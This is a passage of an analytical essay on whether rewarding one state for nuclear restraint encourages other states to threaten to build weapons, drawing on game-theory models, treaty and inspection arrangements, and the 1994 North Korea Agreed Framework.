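# Whether paying one state for restraint invites others to threaten to build

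## The worry, and what evidence would confirm it

Payment for restraint means giving a state money, technology, security guarantees or status in return for halting a dangerous program or never starting one. The best-known cases are nuclear. In 1994, for example, the United States and its partners promised North Korea reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on its plutonium program. Critics have long worried that states outside the deal, seeing what the paid state received, may start a dangerous program they don't yet have, or pretend to, in order to earn a similar reward. The same worry applies to proposals to compensate states that hold back from developing advanced AI.

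The worry is that paying one state to stop its nuclear program raises the expected return on every other program, because other governments then have some reason to think they could be paid to stop theirs. *Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon 2010), an MIT dissertation on rewards and sanctions, describes this view in order to dispute it. The most pessimistic version holds that any payment for nuclear compliance will lead other states to pursue weapons in the hope of bribes, weakening the international effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its defenders usually cite the Munich agreement of 1938 and the appeasement of Hitler.

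Reardon replied that two conditions would have to hold. Other states must be fairly sure of a similar reward, even if they are openly practicing extortion. The expected reward must also outweigh the cost of the program and the risk of getting nothing or being punished. Reardon thought both conditions unlikely. Few of the states with the technical means to start a weapons program have ever done so, which suggests governments do not take the decision lightly. Punishment is also a real risk. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, describes a period of several years in which a state seeking the bomb is exposed to sanctions, sabotage and air strikes, such as the Israeli raid on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

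The chance of payment needed to make building worthwhile depends on how much a state already values the capability, as some invented figures show. In this example, a program costs $4 billion, including the expected punishment, and a government that gives it up receives $5 billion. A government with no other use for the program needs a more than 80 percent chance of payment before starting makes sense. A government that values the capability at $3.5 billion for its own defense would lose only $0.5 billion by building without payment. Because it would gain $1.5 billion by selling the program rather than keeping it, a chance of payment just above one in three is enough to make building worthwhile. So if the worry is correct, the effect should appear first among states that had their own reasons to build. Unfortunately, outsiders also find those states' motives the hardest to read.

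### The nuclear background

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between the five original nuclear powers (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia) and all other members, which agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Reuters' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) lists the treaty's aims as halting the spread of weapons-making capability, guaranteeing every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and moving the five powers toward phasing out their arsenals.

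Two industrial processes complicate the bargain because both can supply either a power station or a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, points out that the treaty prohibits neither, provided that the country permits international monitoring. A member can therefore come fairly close to a weapon without breaking any rule, which specialists call nuclear latency. Latency gives a government something to bargain with. Only a handful of countries have acquired the technology, and most of them have put off building weapons or decided against it. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, argued that such states pause before building weapons because they are using the technology to bargain for concessions.

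Outsiders' knowledge of a country's nuclear program depends largely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), an ordinary safeguards agreement in practice lets the agency inspect only what a government has declared. An Additional Protocol, which states join voluntarily, gives inspectors wider powers to demand information and investigate undeclared sites. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed one, and 146 of these protocols were in force. Where no protocol applies, a government can more easily hide a real program or hint at one that does not exist.

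The United States adds conditions of its own. Before American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel to a country, US law requires a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The partner must obtain US consent before it enriches or reprocesses material the United States supplied. Under a stricter version, which officials and experts have called the gold standard, the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing entirely. The United Arab Emirates accepted that condition in 2009, but the Act does not require it, and the 2014 US agreement with Vietnam left it out. The president must send the text of each agreement to Congress, so a government negotiating today can read the terms earlier partners obtained.

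### Four effects, and an opposite one

Critics who warn that paying one state will lead others to imitate it tend to treat at least four effects as a single danger. These effects differ in how much they burden the imitator and how much harm they do. To tell them apart, suppose a state called Arvenia abandons a half-built enrichment plant, and the United States rewards it with two reactors and a defense treaty. Arvenia's neighbor, Belmar, has followed the talks closely.

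*New entry* occurs if Belmar starts a real program because it expects to be paid to stop. Foreign intelligence services would see engineers changing jobs, orders for centrifuge parts and perhaps excavation in a hillside, just as they would if Belmar wanted the bomb itself. This effect is the most expensive of the four for Belmar. It is also the most dangerous, because the payer may refuse to pay or Belmar may decide not to sell, leaving a plant that would not otherwise exist.

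*Feigned interest* is much cheaper. Belmar's ministers give speeches about the nuclear option, commission a feasibility study and leak it to a newspaper. If this costs half a billion dollars, a one in ten chance of the $5 billion payment covers it, although a payer would presumably offer less for a feasibility study than for a factory. The early stages of a sincere program and an insincere one may look alike from outside. Benson (2012) and a co-author included this difficulty in a model of bargaining between a would-be nuclear state and a government trying to stop it. The state knows whether it is a "normal" type, which would gain little from having weapons, or a "motivated" type, which really wants them. The government does not know, and must decide whether to pay or use force. A normal type that hopes for payment therefore has a reason to behave like a motivated one.

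Analysts can mistake bargaining for real interest in nuclear weapons, or dismiss real interest as bargaining. They used to dismiss pro-nuclear talk in US-allied countries as what Dalton calls "attempted security bargaining", but Dalton now thinks such talk has become common enough to take seriously.

In a *matching demand*, Belmar, which was already negotiating to buy reactors, also asks for a defense treaty because Arvenia got one. It neither starts a weapons program nor pretends to. Observers at the talks would easily notice the new demand. The payer has to give more or accept looser conditions for Belmar, but neither outcome is a new weapons program. Looser conditions can still matter later if they leave Belmar free to enrich uranium.

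*Supplier precedent* involves a different actor, the exporter. Suppose another exporter already wanted to sell Belmar a reactor on terms that the usual supply rules forbid. It now says that because the Americans made an exception for Arvenia, it is entitled to make one too. Outsiders would see a contract and a diplomatic note defending it by citing the Arvenia deal. Belmar may not have asked for anything. Another supplier could similarly cite the exemption from supply rules that the United States won for India after their 2005 civil nuclear deal. Such cases are hard to judge because a seller that always intended to go ahead would still welcome the excuse.

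Volpe recommends that Washington offer allies "substantial packages" of political, economic and military assistance before they have any enrichment or reprocessing capability, because a finished plant is expensive to buy out. Volpe acknowledges a "high risk of moral hazard". But if governments are paid for never starting, they don't need to build anything to qualify, which should make starting a program less attractive. It probably also makes them more likely to feign interest or demand matching packages, because every country without a plant becomes a plausible claimant.

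A visible reward can also encourage a government to give up a program it already has. Imagine that Belmar has been running a costly enrichment program for ten years and doubts that anyone would reward it for stopping. Arvenia's reactors are evidence that someone would, so Belmar offers to trade. The same payment thus makes a program more attractive both to start and to give up. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger, because that depends on how many governments have programs, how many don't, and how close each is to changing course. Governments that make these deals sometimes count on others to copy the restraint as well as ask for the reactors. When President Obama sent the Emirati agreement to Congress in 2009, the accompanying letter said that it could become a "model for other countries in the region", as Kerr and Nikitin record.

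### What moral hazard means here

Economists speak of moral hazard when a reward or protection encourages the behavior it was meant to limit. A fully insured driver, for example, may take less care. Reardon admits that the analogy with payments to nuclear states is loose. An insurer compensates careless and careful drivers alike, so the true parallel would be a government that pays whether or not the other side is extorting it. If a government pays only for valuable concessions, Reardon thinks observers learn only that it bargains shrewdly. This seems too generous, because a third state may well decide to acquire something valuable to give up, such as an enrichment plant. But a payer known to insist on real concessions does give states little reason to bluff.

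The paid state may also misbehave. Arvenia might take the reactors and keep enriching in secret, or come back two years later and demand a third. Reardon's definition of moral hazard includes renewed demands from the same partner, and many critics of the North Korean deal had such behavior in mind. But these are failures between the two parties. Cheating is mainly a problem of monitoring, which Reardon considers well understood, and better inspections or payment in installments can reduce it. Neither remedy does much to stop Belmar from imitating Arvenia. A deal could tempt a neighbor even if Arvenia dismantled its plant and satisfied the inspectors, and it could collapse amid accusations of fraud without anyone else having imitated it.

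### The standard of evidence

Reardon called moral hazard perhaps the weakest area in the research on rewards. Scholars and officials often assert the problem but rarely give an example. Three kinds of evidence would help confirm it.

Timing is the easiest to check. If Belmar began its program before it could have known about Arvenia's payment, then the payment did not cause the program, although Belmar might still exaggerate the program afterwards. A later start proves little on its own. Nuclear programs take years to organize, and any of the elections, arms purchases and border incidents during that time might explain the decision.

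Belmar's own records would be far stronger evidence. Minutes in which ministers discuss Arvenia's reactors and conclude that Belmar needs a plant to trade away would come close to settling the question. For feigned interest, internal papers may be the only good evidence, since the public conduct is designed to mislead. Public statements are harder to interpret, because a government may sound tempted by the bomb to get money, or sound open to a deal to gain time to build one. Matching demands are an exception, because the demand is itself the effect the worry predicts. If a negotiator cites Arvenia's treaty as grounds for one with Belmar, that is most of the proof needed.

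The remaining test is to compare what Belmar did with what it would have done if no other state had been paid. This step is easy to skip when a state has plainly bargained with its program. But using enrichment as a bargaining chip doesn't prove that a government built the plant for that purpose, let alone that it did so because another state was paid. Ideally, the comparison would be between states that faced similar threats, only some of which had reason to expect payment.

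Such comparisons are hard to find because security fears can readily explain nearly every case. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states with some public debate about nuclear weapons, and traces the debates to threats from Russia, China and North Korea and to doubts about American protection. The same problem arises with Iran. Its members of parliament debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The United States and Israel had attacked Iran that year, so anyone attributing the debate to rewards paid to another state would first have to rule out the attacks as the cause.

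Regional rivalry makes it harder to tell whether a payment encouraged another state to build. Dalton suggests that a German bomb would lead Poland to want one, and that a Japanese program would probably push South Korea the same way. In pairs like these, each country reacts to its neighbor's weapons program whether or not anyone pays the neighbor to stop. Payers offer money where there is already a program to worry about, so Arvenia's program prompts both the payment and Belmar's fear. If Belmar then starts to build, an observer could easily blame the payment for what the fear caused. An observer could also miss a real effect of the payment. Closing Arvenia's plant removes one of Belmar's reasons for wanting a plant, so Belmar might not build one even though the payment had made building more tempting.

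## What formal models predict when other states are watching

Governments that refuse to pay for restraint sometimes defend the refusal as a warning to others. There are few clean historical comparisons to test that defense, so much of the case for it rests on game theory models, the first of which were about shops. In these models, economists specify what each player wants and knows, then work out what the players would do.

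### A reputation for refusing

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a company with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that costs them both money, and all the later rivals see which it chooses. In the nuclear version, the chain is the payer and the rivals are third states. Opening a shop is starting a program, sharing the market is paying, and the price war is a refusal backed by sanctions or force.

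Selten reasoned backward from the last town. Suppose there are twenty towns. In the twentieth, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, foreseeing this, opens. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change what happens in the twentieth, so it has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first, so every rival opens and the chain never fights. Most people would expect the chain to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest, and Selten called this conflict a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning". For payers the result would be oddly comforting, because if every state already knows that the payer will give in, no state learns anything from a payment.

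The paradox depends on everyone being certain that the chain loses by fighting and that everyone else knows it. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes instead that rivals think the chain is almost certainly an ordinary one that a price war would hurt, but might be a tough one that would rather fight than share a market. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing a market once would prove that it was ordinary, and every later rival would open a store.

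Even a small suspicion that the chain is tough can keep most rivals away. Suppose a rival gains half a unit if the chain shares the market and loses half a unit in a price war, and that rivals initially see a one in ten chance that the chain is tough. A rival opens only if it thinks sharing is at least as likely as a price war. If the chain then fights, suspicion at least doubles, because a tough chain always fights and the rival had put the chance of a fight at no more than half. A suspicion of one in ten can double only a few times before it reaches certainty. Kreps and Wilson showed that no rival opens while four or more towns remain, so in a run of twenty towns the first seventeen rivals stay away. The eighteenth opens. An ordinary chain fights it one time in three, so the overall chance of a price war, including the chance that the chain is tough, is 40 percent. If the chain does fight,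 suspicion rises to one in four and the next rival may stay away. Even an initial suspicion of one in a thousand keeps rivals away when more than ten towns are left.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches much the same result from a different uncertainty about the chain. In this model the chain does lose by fighting, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Even that small chance gives them reason to predict its future conduct from its past conduct. A few rivals expect such large profits that they would open even if a price war were certain. Early in the game the chain fights them anyway, to deter later rivals.

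This is the best theoretical support for the worry that paying one state invites others to threaten to build. A government that pays once shows that it is willing to pay, and every state that deals with it later can act on that information. Researchers have since tested the prediction on volunteers in laboratory experiments. How far it applies to nuclear diplomacy depends on some easily overlooked features of the shops in the model.

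One assumption in Kreps and Wilson's model is that the chain is either tough in every town or ordinary in every town, so sharing a single market shows for good that it is ordinary. How much a government would lose by refusing to pay, however, varies a great deal from case to case. If it pays Arvenia, the invented state of the previous section, because a war there would devastate an ally's capital, it has revealed little about how it would treat Belmar, which it could sanction with little loss to itself. The less the two cases have in common, the less Belmar should conclude from the payment. Onlookers would learn more if the government paid when refusing would have done it little harm.

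Kreps and Wilson also found that a chain gives in to the first rival if it cares too little about later towns. If an undisturbed market is worth twice what a price war costs, this happens when the chain values a profit in the next town at less than a third of the same profit today. A government that expects to leave office before the next claimant appears may well be that impatient. Governments also don't know how many claimants they will face. Milgrom and Roberts showed that when the series of rivals is endless, a credible threat to fight is one stable outcome among many, so the theory permits a reputation for refusing but does not predict one.

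The hardest case for a state that refuses to pay is a challenger with its own reasons to build. Kreps and Wilson analyzed a single rival who can return repeatedly and might profit even from a price war. Neither side knows how much the other gains or loses from fighting, so each holds out in the hope that the other will quit first, and both lose money in the meantime. A state that wants the bomb for its defense resembles this rival more than it resembles a shopkeeper who is deterred by news of a price war in another town.

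### How much deterrence a refusal has to buy

Even where refusal deters other states, it may be worse than paying. Suppose paying a state costs 10, while refusing it does harm equivalent to 30, counting the sanctions, the risk of war and the danger of living with its program. Suppose also that each state drawn in by the payment must receive 10, and that refusal would deter all of them. Paying then costs 20 in total if it draws in one other state and 30 if it draws in two, which equals the harm from refusing. Refusal is better only if the payment would draw in more than two states.

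Deterrence is rarely complete, however. Suppose half of the later claimants would come forward regardless of how the payer treated the first one. To keep its reputation, the payer must refuse them too, at 30 each. With ten later claimants, refusing costs 30 for the first state and 150 for the five that come anyway, or 180 in all, while paying everyone costs 110. Adding more claimants widens the gap. On these figures, refusal can cost less than paying only if it deters more than two-thirds of later claimants. That threshold depends on the 3 to 1 ratio between the cost of refusing and the cost of paying, and a payer that could refuse for 12 would need to deter a much smaller share.

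Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, objected to the chain-store argument on different grounds. A real government has limited resources, and fighting one challenger uses up what it needs to threaten the next. Suppose the payer in the example has 40 to spend. If it refuses the first state, it has 10 left, and everyone can see that this is too little to refuse again. If it pays the first state, it has 30 left, exactly enough to refuse the next one. As long as the threat to refuse works, the payer never spends the 30, so the same reserve can deter several states in turn. Conceding to one state may therefore deter the others better than resisting would. Britain's concessions to the United States around 1900, as British worry about Germany grew, fit this pattern.

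Treisman's argument holds only if onlookers understand why the payer conceded. If Belmar thinks the payer was saving its strength, it makes no threat. If Belmar thinks the payer was soft, it makes a threat of its own, as Kreps and Wilson's model predicts. A payer can encourage the first reading by conceding where refusal would clearly have done it the most harm, and by keeping enough strength in reserve that nobody doubts it could refuse the next claimant.

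### Verdier's three tiers

The chain-store models deal with resolve and are of little use for deciding how much to offer, or to whom. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, started from the differences between states and worked out which mix of rewards and threats would restrain the most states for the least money.

In Verdier's model the nuclear powers act as a single payer, and every other state has one local rival, as Brazil had in Argentina. The intensity of the rivalry is *z*, and building weapons costs *c*. If neither rival builds, both get 0. If both build, each loses *c*. A state that builds alone gains *z* − *c*, while its unarmed rival loses *z*. If *z* is larger than *c*, the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma: each is tempted to build, although both would do better if neither did. Verdier treats *z* as the state's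 compliance cost because it is what the state gives up by staying unarmed.

The payer offers each state a payment *a* for giving up weapons. It threatens a sanction *d* against states that turn the offer down and a sanction *s* against states that take the money and cheat. Inspectors fail to catch a cheat with probability *q*. In the outcome that Verdier studies, the payer sets

*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

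*s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*

The payment equals the benefit of having weapons, minus the cost of building them and the penalty for refusing the deal. For a state with a benefit *z* of 8, a cost *c* of 3 and a penalty *d* of 1, the payment has to be 4. If inspectors miss half of all cheats, the sanction for cheating has to be 6, but if they miss only one in five, 2.25 is enough. If the penalty for refusing rises from 1 to 3, the payment falls to 2, but with the weaker inspectors the sanction for cheating has to rise to 8. Verdier explains that heavier pressure to join brings in more reluctant states, which are then harder to keep honest. The formula also suggests a simpler reason, which is that a state that receives less has less to lose if inspectors catch it.

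States fall into tiers because negotiating takes effort. With a general treaty, the payer negotiates only once but gives every member the same terms, so it overpays those that would have settled for less. Separate deals avoid the overpayment, but the payer has to negotiate each one.

A simplified version with ten invented states, and no sanctions, shows how the tiers arise. The states' compliance costs, now counted net of what building would cost them, run from 1 to 10. Each state's restraint is worth 12 to the payer, and every negotiation costs 2.5. The payer does best with a general treaty that pays each member 3, which the three states with the lowest costs accept. Raising that payment to 4 would bring in the fourth state but cost 7 more, because the first three would also get an extra 1 each. A separate deal with the fourth state costs only 6.5, so the payer makes one with it and with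 each state up to the ninth. Bringing in the tenth would cost 12.5, more than its restraint is worth, so the payer leaves it out. The treaty and the separate deals together gain the payer 42.5. Separate deals alone would gain 40.5, and the best possible treaty alone only 33.5.

Verdier matched each tier to real countries. Countries such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, at peace with their neighbors, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty early and would probably have done so for less. Saint Lucia, in one of Verdier's examples, would comply even if it had to pay to do so. The countries in the middle tier needed something extra. Norway dropped the nuclear option once it had NATO's protection, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the treaty with the help of American mediation and money. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. Verdier thinks India would have joined only if the nuclear powers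 disarmed, which they could not do without weakening the protection they had promised to the middle tier. Like Treisman's payer, they could satisfy one claimant only by giving up some of what restrained the others.

To test the theory, Verdier examined when countries ratified the treaty. The preferred model covers 157 countries and estimates how a country's circumstances affected its chance of ratifying if it had not yet done so. A long-running rivalry with another state lowered that chance by 41 percent. A defense guarantee from a superpower raised it by 71 percent. A typical increase in American aid changed it by only about 4 percent. Richer and more populous countries, which could more easily afford weapons, took longer to join.

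These results fit the model, but two things weaken them as evidence about payment. First, the effects of rivalry and guarantees appeared only after Verdier controlled for membership in the Rio Pact, a defense treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members were unusually slow to ratify the Nonproliferation Treaty, and Verdier had no ready explanation for this. Second, many of the guarantees were not given in exchange for signing. NATO, for example, was almost twenty years old when the treaty opened for signature.

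The test also barely measures the effect on third states. In the model, the payment a state requires depends on its own rivalry, its own building costs and the sanctions it faces, not on what the payer gave anyone else. Oddly, even the rival's restraint makes no difference, because arming is worth *z* − *c* more than restraint whether the rival arms or not. In the data, however, countries were somewhat more likely to ratify once their neighbors had, although the result is statistically weak. If it is real, it is slight evidence for the opposite effect described earlier, in which one state's restraint removes another's reason to build. Verdier found no sign that growing membership worldwide made countries more likely to ratify.

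Verdier comes closest to describing moral hazard when discussing the International Monetary Fund. Under the Bretton Woods system set up in 1944, any member in difficulty could draw on the fund. It was designed for needy states, but Verdier argues that countries capable of monetary discipline also pursued looser policies than they needed to, because they could count on the fund in an emergency. The nuclear model doesn't allow for this kind of change in behavior, because each state's costs are fixed.

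The model also assumes that everyone knows every state's compliance cost. Verdier made this assumption because hidden information "would detract from the primary interest of this study". That seems a fair simplification for explaining why the treaty has tiers. But it rules out feigned interest, since a state can't exaggerate a cost that the payer already knows.

### When the payer has to guess

The same ten states show what happens without that assumption. For simplicity, negotiation now costs nothing. A payer that knows each state's compliance cost offers each state exactly that amount, so it spends 55 in total on restraint worth 120 and gains 65.

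Now suppose that each state knows its own cost, while the payer knows only that the costs run from 1 to 10. A state with a cost of 2 can gain by acting as if its cost were 9, citing national pride and threats on its borders. Since the payer can't tell such a state from one whose cost really is 9, the best it can do is offer every state the same take-it-or-leave-it price. At a price of 6, six states accept and the payer gains 6 on each, or 36 altogether. The four states with the highest costs refuse and keep their programs. At a price of 5 or 7, the payer would gain 35.

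The payer is 29 worse off when the costs are hidden. Of this, 15 is overpayment to states that would have accepted less, which is a loss to the payer but does no further harm. The other 14 is the net value of the four deals that no longer happen, although both sides could have gained from them. This seems the more serious loss, because the four states left out are the ones that want the capability most.

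Other states watching can also spoil an otherwise worthwhile deal. Suppose the payer considers a special offer of 8 to the state whose cost really is 8. On its own, the deal would gain the payer 4. But if the other states see the offer and can pass themselves off as equally reluctant, the payer will have to offer 8 to everyone. Eight states would then accept, and the payer's total gain would fall from 36 to 32. A sensible payer therefore turns down the deal, and the state with a cost of 8 goes on building. The harm comes from feigned interest and matching demands, which the previous section described as the cheaper and milder effects. Here they leave a real program in place, even though no state has started one in order to be paid.

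The payer could ask for proof of reluctance, for instance by paying extra only to states with a working enrichment plant. Speeches and feasibility studies would then earn nothing. But if the extra payment is 3 and a plant costs 2, a state with no interest in enrichment can make a profit of 1 by building a plant and giving it up. If the plant costs 4, the state would lose 1. So whenever the extra payment exceeds the cost of the proof, demanding proof leads some states that would have feigned interest to build plants instead. The high cost of nuclear plants helps the payer, but the rewards that states have asked for are also large.

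### Factories and forests

Environmental economists have studied the entry of new factories for decades. *The Theory of Environmental Policy* (Baumol and Oates, 1988) compares a tax on pollution with a subsidy for reducing it. Both give an existing factory the same incentive at the margin, because emitting one more ton leaves it $2 worse off whether it pays $2 for each ton it emits or receives $2 for each ton it avoids. But the tax lowers the industry's profits, while the subsidy raises them. In time the subsidy attracts new firms and keeps failing ones open, so total pollution can rise even as every factory becomes cleaner.

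If a hundred factories emit 10 tons each, they emit 1,000 tons in all. A subsidy that persuades each to cut back to 6 tons lowers the total to 600. But if the subsidy also attracts another 67 factories that emit 6 tons each, the total rises to 1,002, slightly more than before the subsidy. Critics later made a related charge against a scheme that paid factories to destroy a waste gas.

The result depends on newcomers being able to enter and claim the subsidy. If the government pays only factories that were open on a fixed date, and everyone believes it will keep to that date, the subsidy attracts no new factories. A state paying for nuclear restraint can't easily make such a promise. A new program in Belmar would be as dangerous as an old one, and refusing to pay because Belmar started too late would not reduce the danger. But starting a nuclear program takes years and may provoke an attack,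 while opening a factory is routine, so Baumol and Oates's result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

*The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad, 2016) models a forest owner who is tempted to cut the trees down and a buyer who wants them left standing. Suppose cutting would earn the owner 3 and the standing forest is worth 10 to the buyer, so a price of 5 would benefit both. If the owner is confident that the buyer will pay soon, the owner leaves the trees alone, and a buyer who can see that they are safe has no reason to pay now. If the buyer never pays, the owner cuts, which gives the buyer a reason to pay. Neither situation can last, so the buyer might pay at any time and the owner might cut at any time. As a result, some forests are cut down even though both sides would have gained by saving them.

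By this argument, a third state with no program and no evident wish for one has nothing to sell, so a visible payment to its neighbor shouldn't by itself make it expect a reward. But the argument also implies that, to be paid, such a state would have to become less predictable. The uncertainty has to be genuine, because if no state ever went ahead with a program after failing to get an offer, payers would learn to ignore them all. Volpe's advice, described earlier, to reward allies before they have any enrichment or reprocessing plant has the same problem, since the payer would have to spend money when the danger looks smallest and waiting looks safest.

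### What inspections change

*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010), discussed earlier for its "normal" and "motivated" states, contains a version of Harstad's standoff. In the model, the payer can't see whether the state has armed. If the state were sure of an offer, it would save the expense of building, because it could take the money unarmed. But if the payer knew that the state had not built anything, it would offer nothing. Arming for certain in order to be paid is therefore not a stable strategy. The payer makes offers only when it is unsure whether the state has armed, and only when it prefers buying the state off to attacking it or living with the risk.

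In *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, Benson and Wen (2012) then added inspectors, who show the payer whether the state has armed but not how badly it wanted the weapons. They found that a state can extract more money if it is inspected than if it keeps its program secret. Wherever a secretive state has some chance of payment, an inspected one is certain to be paid, and in some other situations only the inspected state has any chance. The payer is more willing to pay because it runs less risk of wasting its money on a state that has no weapons to give up.

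That generosity can lead even a state that doesn't want weapons to build them, as some invented figures show. Suppose the state is equally likely to be motivated or normal. A motivated state values the weapons at 4, and the payer would lose 10 if such a state kept them. A normal state has no use for them and poses no threat. Building costs either kind 3, and attacking an armed state would cost the payer 6. When inspectors report that the state has armed, the payer expects to lose 5 by doing nothing and 6 by attacking, so it offers 4. Knowing this, both kinds of state build. The normal state spends 3 on weapons it doesn't want and hands them over for 4, gaining 1. Accurate inspections make this new entry possible. Benson and Wen's normal state never arms under secrecy over part of the range in which this happens.

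Inspections can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the payer fears the weapons so much that it would attack any state it caught building them. Suppose also that the weapons' value to the state in that war would exceed the cost of building them, but not that cost plus the damage from the attack. With inspectors present, a state can avoid the attack by staying unarmed, so neither kind arms, and the payer neither attacks nor pays. Without inspectors, staying unarmed does not protect a state from attack, so both kinds arm and the payer goes to war. Better information makes it easier for the payer to do whatever it was inclined to do, so a state watching from outside needs to know whether the payer responds to a discovered program with an offer or an air strike.

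Benson and Wen's model has one payer, one state and no onlookers, and the state builds a finished weapon in a single step. A real government that built only to be paid to stop would spend years exposed to attack before it had much to trade, so the certain profit in the example is surely too optimistic. Adding an onlooker would probably strengthen the temptation to build for payment. Belmar can learn from a payment to Arvenia that the payer dreads another nuclear state and is reluctant to fight one. Belmar did not know either fact for certain, and both raise the price it can hope for. Inspectors in Belmar can keep it from claiming a centrifuge hall it hasn't built, but they can't tell the payer why a real one is there.

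A payer could avoid rewarding construction by paying inspected states that have built nothing. Benson and Wen see something like this in the technical help that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives to treaty members, which came to $114 million in 2010 for 890 projects in fields such as health, farming and nuclear safety. They take it as support for their finding that inspections and payments go together, but it fits their model poorly, because unarmed states receive nothing in the model. The payments look more like those of Harstad's reluctant buyer. They average about $128,000 a project, a small sum for giving up the bomb, and most of the recipients were never likely to build one.

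## North Korea: payments for a nuclear freeze and their effect on others

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors examine two sites where they suspected it had hidden waste from plutonium production, and it threatened to withdraw from the treaty. The crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework, in which the United States agreed to reward North Korea for freezing its nuclear program, even though North Korea was breaking the treaty's rules. Critics warned that other states would copy North Korea, and they named Iran as a likely imitator. They made this prediction early and in public, so it can be checked against what Iran did.

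### The terms and the deliveries

North Korea promised to shut down a small working reactor, stop building two larger ones and close the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel. Inspectors would monitor the freeze. But it did not have to dismantle these facilities until the new reactors it was to receive were nearly finished, and it could put off the disputed inspections for about five years.

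According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, an international consortium was to supply two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by 2003. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The Congressional Research Service (2002) gives only 50,000 tons for 1995. The United States also offered formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both governments agreed to reduce trade barriers and open liaison offices. Light-water reactors are a standard type for power stations. They produce plutonium too, but they run on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, and their used fuel doesn't need reprocessing.

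The new reactors promised to North Korea were worth about $4 billion in 1994. *Lessons of the Agreed Framework for Using Engagement as a Nonproliferation Tool* (Martin, 1999) put the cost at $4.6 billion, of which South Korea had agreed to pay 70 percent and Japan 20 percent. The US government paid mainly for the oil and promised Congress that its share would stay below $30 million a year. Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculated in a 1997 essay for the Hoover Institution that the new reactors would have eight times the electrical capacity of those North Korea was giving up. The oil equaled more than 40 percent of the country's annual oil imports.

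Much of the package never arrived. The first oil came in January 1995, but Congress was reluctant to pay and some later shipments were late. Workers did not begin clearing the ground for the reactors until the fall of 1996, according to History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?*, an article critical of Washington's record. They poured the first concrete only in August 2002. The United States did little to relax its sanctions until June 2000. In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had a secret uranium enrichment program, and the oil stopped soon afterwards. The consortium never finished either reactor.

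The deal therefore looked better to other governments in the winter of 1994, when it promised North Korea two modern reactors at almost no cost, than it did by 2003, when North Korea had received eight years of fuel oil and an unfinished building site. Any temptation to copy North Korea should have been strongest in the first few years, which is also when critics expected Iran to act.

### The objection in 1994 and 2007

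The complaints began the week the two sides reached agreement, and the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Deal Least Risky of U.S. Options* reported several. David Albright, of the Institute for Science and International Security, said that the deal was "not a good precedent if you want to strengthen safeguards". He worried that if North Korea could postpone inspections it was already legally bound to accept, other treaty members might conclude that the duty was negotiable. Douglas Paal, a former official in the first Bush administration, called the deal "the first purchase of its kind". Senator Bob Dole objected to the price. The article also cited unnamed critics who thought Iran might adopt North Korea's "formula for economic development by way of nuclear blackmail".

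Gilinsky and Henry Sokolski, who had worked on nonproliferation at the Pentagon under the same administration, attacked the deal in the Washington Post in 1997. Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework* (1997) summarizes the exchange that followed. They mainly objected that North Korea kept its old plants and could still threaten to restart them. Replying to a defender of the deal, Gilinsky added that the reactors had made it hard "to argue with a straight face" against Russia's plan to sell similar ones to Iran. Weeks's *Iran and North Korea* (1999) records the broader objection that rewarding hostile states may lead others to imitate them in the hope of similar benefits.

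Critics made the argument again in 2007, when six-country talks produced a new agreement worth some $400 million in aid to North Korea, including a million tons of fuel oil. North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon the previous October. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, told The Washington Times (2007) that the deal was a bad signal to Iran. He thought it would lead would-be nuclear states to expect a reward "if you hold out long enough and wear down the State Department negotiators". Sokolski predicted that it would be harder to persuade other governments to be tough on Iran.

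These warnings predict different things. The critics of 1994 feared that Iran would use a nuclear program to extract money. Bolton warned that a government that already had a program might now bargain longer. Sokolski's prediction was about the countries putting pressure on Iran, so it could come true even if Iran learned nothing from North Korea.

### The defenders' answer

Defenders of the 1994 deal replied that the alternatives, including war, were worse. In June 1994 President Clinton said he would ask the UN Security Council for sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as a declaration of war. When a reporter asked the US Air Force chief of staff whether American forces could stop a North Korean attack before it reached Seoul, he could not say.

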